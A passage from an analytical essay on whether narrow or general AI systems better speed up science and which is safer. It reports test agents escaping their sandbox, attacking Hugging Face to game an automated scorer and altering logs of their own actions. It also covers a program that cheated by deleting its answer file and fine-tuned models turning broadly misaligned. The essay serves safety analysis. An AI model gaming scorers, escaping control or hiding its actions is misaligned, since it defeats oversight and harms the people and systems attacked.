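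This is a good argument about the whole economy, but it applies less to laboratories. A general system that only did research would also have to wait for somebody to build the helium plants. Usefulness and danger increase together mainly in systems whose value comes from replacing people. AlphaFold is useful because it is accurate, and making it more accurate would not give it more freedom to act.

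### Mathematics

General-purpose models have overtaken specialists most clearly in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the specialist systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, and took up to three days on some problems. In 2025 a version of Gemini Deep Think scored 35 within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours each. It read the problems in ordinary language, without anyone translating them into the formal language Lean, and the contest's officials graded its answers. OpenAI reported the same score for one of its general models, but the company had former medallists grade the answers.

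The general models came a year later, faced different problems, and may well have used more computing power. Their developers had also trained them heavily on mathematics. The comparison is evidence that breadth doesn't have to make a system worse, but because of these differences it doesn't prove that breadth made the general models better.

Progress since then has been fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems from Epoch AI whose answers a program can check. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. Epoch runs the test independently, although OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and received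 many of its problems. A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning was sound.

Research is a harder test, because nobody knows the answer in advance. Jeannot describes a combinatorics problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in a few hours, after about thirty rounds of exploration. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, using methods from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the question. A program limited to geometry could not have found this disproof, but one that covered all of mathematics and nothing else might have. The result therefore supports breadth across mathematics more than breadth across every subject.

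On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, so mathematicians need to read only the formal statements and can let Lean check the rest. The others need ordinary review, and OpenAI says results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians have had very little time to read the manuscripts, so it is not yet clear how many new theorems they contain.

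If even a few dozen of the important results hold up, general models will have contributed far more to research mathematics than any specialist prover. In that case, Lean's small proof checker, which contains no AI, may be the most valuable narrow program in the field.

### Biology and weather

General models have not replaced specialized ones in weather forecasting. No weather agency seems to use a chatbot in place of a forecasting model. GenCast, a specialized model, predicts more than 80 variables on a grid of about a million points, or over 80 million numbers for each 12-hour step. Price and colleagues report that it produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. A language model that processed these numbers as text would be extremely slow, and its knowledge of history or law would not help.

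Some breadth within a field helps. In *A foundation model for the Earth system*, Cristian Bodnar and colleagues (2025) describe Aurora, a Microsoft model they trained on many kinds of atmospheric data and then adapted to separate tasks. They report that it beat existing operational forecasts of air quality, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones. These tasks share a lot of physics, so learning one can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this benefit when they discuss negative transfer. Aurora is still a narrow system, because it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a contract.

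In biology and chemistry, general models mostly rely on narrow tools. An agent can run AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure, as ChemCrow runs chemical software, and nobody appears to have shown that a chatbot can predict structures equally well by itself. Narrow tools are also better suited to making large numbers of predictions, since using a large language model to reason about every protein in AlphaFold's public database would have been prohibitively expensive.

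*Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry* (2024), by Kevin Jablonka and colleagues, is one of the few direct comparisons of general and narrow systems. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to answer questions about the properties of molecules and materials and the yields of reactions, and compared it with machine-learning models designed for those tasks. GPT-3 often did as well or better, particularly when there were few examples to learn from. A chemist with fifty measurements may therefore do better with a general model, while a field with a large archive like the Protein Data Bank can train an excellent narrow model.

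Even OpenAI has built a specialized model for biology. It took a small version of GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences, to redesign proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells. In *Accelerating life sciences research*, from August 2025, OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences reported that cells treated with the new proteins showed more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells treated with the natural versions. The companies reported this result themselves, and the markers are an early sign of success, not a treatment. Still, OpenAI would have had little reason to make a separate model if general training had been enough.

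### Whole research projects

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, is a group of agents that use Gemini. A scientist gives it a goal. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and the system ranks them through simulated debates. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of parasitic DNA end up in many species of bacteria. They had worked on the question for years and had an unpublished answer. Within two days, the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA takes tails from different viruses and uses them to enter new hosts.

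The result is impressive but easy to overstate, because the Imperial team had published part of the explanation in a 2023 paper that the co-scientist could draw on. The co-scientist also did none of the experiments that confirmed the answer. With the system from the start, Penadés might have avoided testing some wrong ideas, but he would still have needed experiments to confirm the correct explanation.

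A dispute over an enzyme system also shows why outsiders often cannot tell which part of a discovery is a general system's own, since such a system can absorb ideas from papers, users and documents. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something valuable.

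Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on leading models the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and could not find the answers online. The original researchers then judged the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same way.

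Based on their logs, the agents' weakness seems to have been judgement. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and didn't substantially change course afterwards. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of trying something else. They also stopped before spending half of their budget for using the models.

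Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also took part, are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, and they acknowledge that this view could have influenced the work. Still, this is among the best independent evidence available, because the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

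AI companies describe more progress in their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

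Anthropic estimated in the same month that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" includes work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Despite the rise in Claude's share, the company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the human work instantly and at no cost, and everything else stayed the same, Jones's model with θ at −1 would give a speed-up factor of about 1.5. AI companies spend an unusually large share of their research budgets on computing, which would make the gain smaller. Anthropic's figures therefore show that leading a quarter of the work is far from enough to remove the bottlenecks, though AI-led work could still be useful.

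### Which tasks suit which kind

A narrow system is usually the better choice for a task that stays the same, that researchers repeat thousands or millions of times, and for which they have plenty of data in a fixed format. Examples include forecasting the weather, predicting protein structures and controlling a plasma, where a language model would be far too slow. General systems do better at tasks that change from one project to the next, such as reading papers, writing analysis software and suggesting possible explanations for a surprising result. They also do better when a solution requires ideas from distant fields or when there are too few examples to train a narrow system. Neither kind has yet proved reliable at deciding which question is worth months of work.

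Most laboratories will want both general and narrow systems, because each makes the other more valuable. In an invented 100-day project, a team spends 20 days determining a structure, 60 days reading, planning and programming, and 20 days waiting for cells to grow. A narrow system that provides the structure at once cuts the project to 80 days, making it 1.25 times as fast. A general system that halves the reading, planning and programming cuts it to 70 days, or 1.43 times as fast. With both, the project takes 50 days and is twice as fast, whereas multiplying the two gains would make it about 1.8 times as fast. The combined gain is larger because each system saves the same number of days from a project that the other has already shortened.

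A laboratory could measure how much each kind of system speeds research by running similar projects with no AI, with a narrow system, with a general system and with both. Such trials would be more useful than another contest between models, because a laboratory that already has AlphaFold needs to know how much a language model would add.

The two kinds also overlap because general systems now build narrow ones. ERA uses Gemini to write a program for one scientific task, such as combining cell data, and the finished program can run without Gemini. This is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues want from AI, which they would judge by how quickly it acquires new skills rather than by how many it starts with. ERA also resembles Drexler's services that develop other services. In both cases narrow systems do the work, but how quickly new ones appear may depend on a general system.

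The claim that narrow systems are enough for rapid progress therefore depends on whether people or general-purpose AI create them. AlphaFold 2, GenCast and RFdiffusion contain no language model, so scientists could keep using them if general-purpose AI disappeared. AlphaEvolve and ERA would stop working because they use language models to write programs. The programs they had already written would remain, but people would have to write new ones.

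## Whether narrow systems are safer, premise by premise

Many people who prefer narrow systems accept that general-purpose ones may speed up research more. They prefer narrow systems because they think such a system cannot escape its operators' control and gives malicious users no extra power. Their argument has four premises:

1. To escape human control, a system needs knowledge of people, of computers and of its own situation, and it needs to plan far ahead.
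2. A system trained only on data from one domain lacks these abilities.
3. It still lacks them when developers make it stronger or join it to other systems.
4. People can do no more harm with it than with a general-purpose system.

If the first three premises are true, narrow systems carry very little loss-of-control risk, and the fourth limits their misuse risk. A system could satisfy all four premises and still carry error risk or AI-speeding risk, which the argument does not cover.

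### What an escape takes

The best-documented case of AI systems escaping their operators' control is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, a few of which may be impossible to solve. The models ran as agents with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were allowed a very large amount of reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they got out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on a board they improvised from a file-sharing system, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face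 breach* (2026). OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents were responsible.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' logs and concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce an answer to any problem without solving it as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate. They also altered records of their own earlier actions.

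The agents needed detailed knowledge of software and networks. They used facts about their own situation, such as that a scorer would check their work. They also divided up the tasks and kept going for days. Knowledge of people seems to have mattered less, since the agents were mostly trying to deceive a program, and OpenAI's staff missed the attack because their monitoring was inadequate. Deceiving staff who were watching closely would presumably have taken more understanding of people.

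The break-in also involved a goal, which the first premise leaves out. OpenAI's training had rewarded the models for completing tasks, and 93% of the problems they discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. A system with the same knowledge but no goal would have had no reason to attack anyone.

One incident can show that these abilities are enough for an escape, but not that an escape requires them. The Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988, copied itself to thousands of computers without understanding anything, because its author had supplied the necessary knowledge. A careless or malicious designer could similarly give a narrow AI system the means to copy itself.

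No comparable break-in by a narrow system seems to be on record. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, but those were general-purpose models. The closest cases with narrow systems are much more limited. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues describe a program that repaired software by trial and error. Its scorer compared each candidate's output with a file of correct answers, and one candidate got a perfect score by deleting the file and producing no output. This cheating was similar to that at Hugging Face, but the program had no way to find out about other companies' servers or to hide what it had done.

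Narrow software can also do great damage before anyone stops it. In August 2012, a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. It had no knowledge of people and no plan, but it was fast and had permission to trade. The first premise is therefore false for brief losses of control, but much more plausible for lasting ones, in which a system would have to keep avoiding people's attempts to correct it.

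### The case for leaving people out

Some researchers have proposed making even very powerful AI safe by keeping it from learning about people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one version, called "STEM AI". Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what a neural network is computing, to make sure that it was not modelling anything outside those subjects. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought such a system might cure major diseases and produce larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. It would also be much worse at tricking people because it would lack a detailed model of human behaviour.

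His discussion draws on *Thoughts on Human Models* by Kumar and Garrabrant (2019). Their main argument is that people can check a system's work more reliably when the system has no information about them. Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a city, and planners examine the design before anyone builds it. If the system has no information about the planners, a design that looks good to them probably is good, but if it has learned what planners approve of, the design may only look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second case to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

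Suppose, for illustration, that half of the system's designs are good, and planners approve all of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 91% of the approved designs are then good. If the system learns to make bad designs persuasive enough that planners approve 60% of them, that share falls to about 63%.

Programming mistakes are also more dangerous in a system that knows what people value. In Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example, an error reverses the sign of a system's objective, so it pursues the opposite of what its developers wanted. If the objective concerns abstract puzzles, the result may be useless, but if it concerns human preferences, the system could aim for what people most want to avoid. An accurate model of people would also help a system manipulate them or guess which security measures they had overlooked.

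Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about general AI more capable than anything that existed in 2019, and they admit that it would be difficult to build such AI without knowledge of people. Somebody has to turn a vague aim, such as a good transport network, into a precise task, and a system that understands people could help with that. Even if the system doesn't understand people, planners who keep rejecting its designs and adjusting the program will tend to end up with designs that get past their checks, although Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker than with a system that does. Keeping a system ignorant of people also limits how they can supervise it, because a system that learns from people's comments on its reasoning will learn something about those people.

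These difficulties are smaller for today's narrow scientific systems. Scientists have already defined protein folding as a precise task, and they can check a prediction with an experiment. The result does not depend on how persuasive the prediction is.

### The weaknesses of STEM AI

Hubinger himself is unenthusiastic about STEM AI. He thinks the best possible solver of scientific problems would probably have goals that conflict with people's interests. For example, more computing power helps with almost any difficult problem, so a system whose only goal was solving problems could have a reason to take computers from people who were using them. The proposal therefore relies on transparency tools to prevent such goals from developing, which might be easier if the system doesn't model humans.

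Confining a system's attention to science may not be enough either. A STEM AI could create another AI model as part of its solution to a problem, and the second model might consider things that the first did not. Hubinger suggests either preventing the system from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or making sure that any such search ignores long-term consequences. When he wrote, nobody knew how to verify either property in a powerful system.

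His last objection is that STEM AI, even if it works, could advance technology without improving our understanding of AI safety, which is a form of AI-speeding risk. A system that knows nothing about people cannot help researchers make other AI systems respect people's wishes, but it could produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build.

The worry about conflicting goals barely applies to AlphaFold 2, which performs a fixed calculation and doesn't choose actions. It matters more for a future system that can plan research across all of science, but such a system would hardly be narrow. The objection about technology already matters, because it depends on what a system produces, not whether it has goals.

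### What data from one domain can teach

The second premise is very plausible for systems trained on measurements of nature. The protein data behind AlphaFold 2 and the weather records behind GenCast contain no descriptions of engineers, computer networks or AI training. A larger network could find subtler patterns in these data, but it couldn't learn facts they don't contain. Narrow systems that plan also tend to do so only within their domain. AlphaZero can look many moves ahead in chess, but it has no representation of anything outside a board game.

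Data made by people, by contrast, can teach a model about people and their computers. Computer code contains comments, error messages and the addresses of other machines, so a model trained only on code would learn a lot about computers and something about programmers. A narrow tool for finding security flaws could therefore have much of the technical knowledge that the agents used at Hugging Face. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. They think a system trained in an artificially generated virtual world is much less likely to form a model of people than one trained on human text and video.

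A system can also learn about its own situation while it is running. Suppose an optimizer in an automated laboratory keeps learning from its results, and one ingredient makes a sensor give falsely high readings. The optimizer may start using more of that ingredient, exploiting the sensor's error even though it has no model of the sensor. This is far from an escape, but it shows that training data are not the only source of information.

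Developers can at least examine the training data, which is much easier than finding out what a trained network has learned. A useful safety check would cover whether the data include text, code or records of human behaviour, and whether the system keeps learning after release.

### Why a fine-tuned model is not narrow

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, to write code with security flaws. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did so on those questions. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. Betley and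 colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al.), an earlier paper on the same work, reports that the effect did not appear when the training examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as teaching computer security. The model therefore seems to have responded to what the examples implied about the writer's intentions as well as to the code.

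The 20% figure is weak evidence of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies of the effect use about fifty questions or fewer. The results also depend on which AI model judges the answers and on the cutoff score for calling an answer misaligned. Some bad answers may occur because fine-tuning has made the model less competent.

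Domingues and colleagues built a larger test to deal with these problems. It has 3,202 questions and tasks covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. They used it on eight open models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets, and left out questions on the same subject as the training. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with harmless answers. The comparison models barely shifted towards misbehaviour, so the harmful answers probably caused the shift in the other models, rather than fine-tuning in general. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. A company that checks a fine-tuned model with one overall score could therefore miss the kind of misbehaviour that matters most for its product.

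Researchers disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. One explanation is that general training gives a model many characters to imitate, and fine-tuning strengthens a malicious one. Other researchers emphasise the intentions that the data imply, or features of the training process. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This suggests that some of the later behaviour depends on what was already in the model.

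Whatever the exact cause, flawed computer code contains no arguments for enslaving humanity, so the model could produce them only because it had already learned about people and politics from its general training. AlphaFold 2 would predict wrong structures if DeepMind retrained it on them, but it could not start giving violent advice. Emergent misalignment is therefore strong evidence against treating a general model as narrow just because a company has fine-tuned it for one job, but it is not evidence against the safety of systems that are narrow throughout.

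According to Domingues and colleagues, known remedies reduce the effect but do not remove it. Some only hide it, so that a model passes standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training. Anyone buying a specialist AI system for safety reasons should therefore ask whether it began as a general language model.

### Stronger systems and combined ones

Making a narrow system stronger usually means giving it a larger network, more data from the same domain or more time to search. None of these teaches the system about people if the data contain nothing about them. The main exception is a system that designs or trains other AI models, since it could produce something much broader than itself. Hubinger raises this objection about STEM AI, and it also applies to a system that searches for algorithms, even if that system has no goals and runs only on its test machine.

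Narrow systems more commonly stop being narrow when they are joined together. Specialist tools can form part of a general agent, as they do in ChemCrow. The risk depends heavily on what connects them. Suppose a company links a protein designer, a structure predictor and a program that prepares DNA orders. If ordinary software passes files between them in a fixed order, the combination can only design proteins and prepare orders. If a language model decides which tool to use and what to do with the result, the combination can draw on all of that model's knowledge and use the tools in ways that nobody planned.

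Aguirre thinks people can manage such combinations if they keep the important decisions and have guarantees about everything they delegate. In *Keep the Future Human*, he defines a guarantee as a probability for an event, together with a reason to believe it. Engineers already calculate such probabilities for other dangerous machinery. He hopes mathematical proofs will eventually provide them for AI, for instance by showing that a person can always shut a system down. At present, such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

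Guarantees for the separate parts would not be enough, because the combination can do harm even when every part works correctly, as when a reliable protein designer sends a toxin to a reliable ordering program. If a system has ten parts and each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure, the chance that at least one fails is at most 1 in 100, but that figure leaves out harm from parts that work correctly. The third premise is therefore reasonable for narrow systems in a fixed arrangement, but false when a general-purpose agent directs them.

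### A general system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to make AI safe in almost the opposite way. His "Scientist AI" would have broad knowledge, including about people and computers, but no goals. Researchers at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, divide agency into intelligence, the means to act and the pursuit of goals. They want to increase intelligence and limit the other two. In terms of the four-premise argument, Scientist AI would have most of the knowledge needed to escape but no goal that would lead it to try.

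*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its developers would first rewrite its training data to separate facts from claims. For example, a newspaper's report that a drug works would become "this newspaper reported that the drug works", and the system would have to work out whether the drug does work. The system would then have to explain why people say things, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate them.

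Bengio and colleagues would also train the predictor only on a fixed set of data, so the effects of its answers could never serve as a reward. Suppose a system predicts that a bank will fail, customers panic and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Rewarding the system for being right would teach it to make predictions that come true because people believe them. Separate software would handle any searches or actions and would withhold answers if the predicted risk of harm was too high.

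The paper's main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by training score, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

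These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured C or R. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers about safety. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. Emergent misalignment is a reason for caution about C, since training on flawed code greatly increased behaviour that nobody had chosen to reward. But it happened in models that learned by imitating text, and separating facts from claims is meant to prevent that.

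The paper does not describe a finished method for rewriting the data. Its argument also excludes misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor and groups of interacting predictors. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expects Scientist AI to suffer the same kind of alignment failures as agents and doubts that Bengio's method would work. It also questions how an AI system could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly avoids this problem because its predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers.

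In 2026, LawZero made more progress on funding and theory than on a working system. In September, it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for more researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November, gives 2027 as the target for demonstrating the first working products. The first product is planned to be a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI system's planned action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

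If Scientist AI works, it could suggest hypotheses in any field, which no narrow system can do. It would probably be harder to protect from misuse than a weather model, because a malicious user could ask it about anything. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organization is already working on agents that use the predictor. Those agents would need a separate safety argument.

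### Where rules draw the line

In writing rules about narrow systems, governments and campaigners have mostly used the amount of computing in training as a substitute for breadth. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under a rough test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 calculations to train and can generate language, images or video. The Commission makes exceptions for models that pass this test but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as turning speech into text.

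The EU regulates specialist systems mainly according to their use. A system that helps select job applicants is subject to strict rules because of its effect on people, however narrow it is. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, so a biological design tool in a research laboratory can avoid nearly all of the Act's requirements.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold implied that a narrow model could be dangerous even if it took no more calculations to train than an ordinary chatbot. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

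In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training with more than 10^24 calculations and require monitoring above 10^22. Most narrow systems would fall below these limits, and an international body could make exceptions for fields it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

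AlphaFold 2 and Evo 2 show how differently these rules work. AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^22 calculations to train. Evo 2, which has 40 billion weights and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA, took about 2 × 10^24, by the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per letter.

| Rule | AlphaFold 2 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EU test for general-purpose models | Not general-purpose | Probably not general-purpose, because it generates DNA |
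| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Below the reporting threshold | About 20 times the biological threshold |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Allowed without monitoring | Prohibited unless it received an exception |

The amount of computing used to train a narrow system is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to the system's danger. RFdiffusion took far less computing than even the American threshold for biological models, and a model of similar size could specialise in something much more harmful than useful proteins. MIRI's computing limits make more sense for preventing loss of control, since training a system with broad knowledge of the world usually takes a lot of computing. Exceptions for safe fields would still require checking the training data, because a large medical model might have been trained on the same text as a chatbot.

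The EU's approach to fine-tuning has a similar weakness. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Betley and colleagues caused emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples, which takes a tiny fraction of that computing. A better rule would also depend on whether the modification changed the model's behaviour outside the intended task.

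### Misuse, and where each premise fails

The fourth premise is true of most narrow systems. A criminal could use a general-purpose model without safeguards for fraud, cyberattacks and much else, but a plasma controller or a weather model would hardly help. The premise probably fails for some biological design tools, which, as Sandbrink argued, could make the worst possible harm more severe.

A general-purpose agent can run the same design tool, so it is always at least as dangerous as the tool. But much of the danger then comes from the tool, because without it the agent would lack the tool's abilities unless it could build a replacement.

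| System | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, GenCast, GNoME and plasma controllers | None for lasting escapes or serious misuse, on present evidence |
| Models that could design dangerous viruses or toxins | People can do no more harm with it than with a general-purpose system |
| Tools trained on code to find security flaws | Data from one domain exclude knowledge of computers |
| AlphaEvolve, ERA and fine-tuned chatbots | The system learned only from data in one domain |
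| Narrow tools under the direction of a language model | The system stays narrow when joined to others |
| Systems that design or train other AI models | The system stays narrow when made stronger |

The table also indicates which safeguards matter most. A model that could design a dangerous virus cannot escape by itself, so access controls and DNA screening suit it. AlphaEvolve also needs isolation because it contains a general-purpose model.

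## Which fields to speed up first

An AI system can do exactly what its operators want and still make the world more dangerous by helping them develop a dangerous technology. For example, a narrow system might make genetic engineering so cheap and simple that anybody could do it, including terrorists. The economist Matt Clancy gives a similar example in *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez. If science moves 10% faster, a dangerous technique that would have appeared in year ten appears in about year nine, perhaps before anyone has a defence against it. Speeding up other technologies can therefore pose the same kind of risk as speeding up AI, and reducing that risk depends on which fields people choose to speed up.

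### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He doubted that bans on profitable technologies could last, but thought people could influence which technologies came first. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics to arrive before new biological weapons. He called developments that help attackers and defenders equally "neutral" for security, though they may still have other benefits. The policy does not automatically favour narrow AI, since Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, despite its dangers, because it could help with many other risks.

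*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for governments and research funders. It distinguishes risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, as carbon capture modifies a coal power station. Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology unchanged but reduce the harm, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal power. These categories leave out Bostrom's neutral developments, which probably include much ordinary research.

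The order of inventions can matter enormously. Anders Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, points out in a later chapter (Sandberg, *Differential Technology Development*) that vaccines could have been invented before long sea voyages, and could then have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. He also reviews past bans and finds they work best when a technology needs large, visible equipment and few people want it. Bans tend to fail when the technology is cheap, portable and popular, as the American government's limits on encryption software did in the 1990s. A narrow AI model that fits on a laptop is more like encryption software than a uranium plant. Sandberg therefore puts more hope in speeding up protective technologies, which takes only one willing funder, whereas a ban requires nearly everyone to comply.

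Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also has political reasons for preferring defensive technology. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called his position "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration. He argues that free communities survive more easily where defence is easier than attack, as in mountainous Switzerland. If safety depends on one authority that controls all the powerful tools, people need protection from that authority. Buterin would therefore favour cleaner indoor air over mass surveillance as a defence against pandemics, whereas Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting.

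### Whether faster science is good at all

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, weighs the benefits of science against the danger of engineered pandemics. Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science could bring forward a "time of perils", in which small groups can make deadly new viruses.

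In a simplified version of Clancy's model, a parent can pause science for one year, which delays the time of perils by a year. The pause spares the child and grandchild one year each of an extra annual risk of death, d. But the grandchild also loses 0.125% of lifetime wellbeing through lower income and 0.261% through worse health. The pause is worthwhile only if 2d exceeds 0.386%, so d must be above about 0.19% a year. In Clancy's fuller models, the threshold is between about 0.12% and 0.15%.

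He estimated d from a forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, who have a good record on short-term questions, implied an extra risk of about 0.002% a year, and experts on the subject implied about 0.04%. Both are far below the threshold, so faster science looks clearly good if the only harm is deaths in pandemics that civilisation survives.

The risk of extinction makes it much less certain that faster science is good overall. The experts' forecasts imply an extinction risk of about 0.023% a year during the time of perils, over 140 times the superforecasters' figure. On the experts' figure, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of everyone's present wellbeing. On the superforecasters' figure, the threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years.

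Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because the participants who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds to natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. He puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%. This estimate is weakly supported because only 14 of the participants were biosecurity experts, and the forecasts date from 2022, three years before AI wrote its first working virus genomes.

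His model also gives a standard for choosing fields. He assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that his forecasts no longer apply, so the time of perils lasts about 50 years on average. Starting it a year early makes it about 2% longer. An extra year of science therefore has to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2% to keep the total extinction risk from rising. Science typically cuts ordinary death rates by only about 0.26% a year. Research aimed at the danger might do much better, and a defensive tool that doesn't hasten the danger doesn't have to meet this standard.

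Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a fund that invests in AI, are more favourable to speed. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they point out that standing still is also risky if dangerous technologies already exist. Suppose humanity needs 40 years at its present pace to get through a stage with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 3.9%. At twice the pace, the stage lasts 20 years and the total risk falls to about 2%. Richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise with technology at first and then fall.

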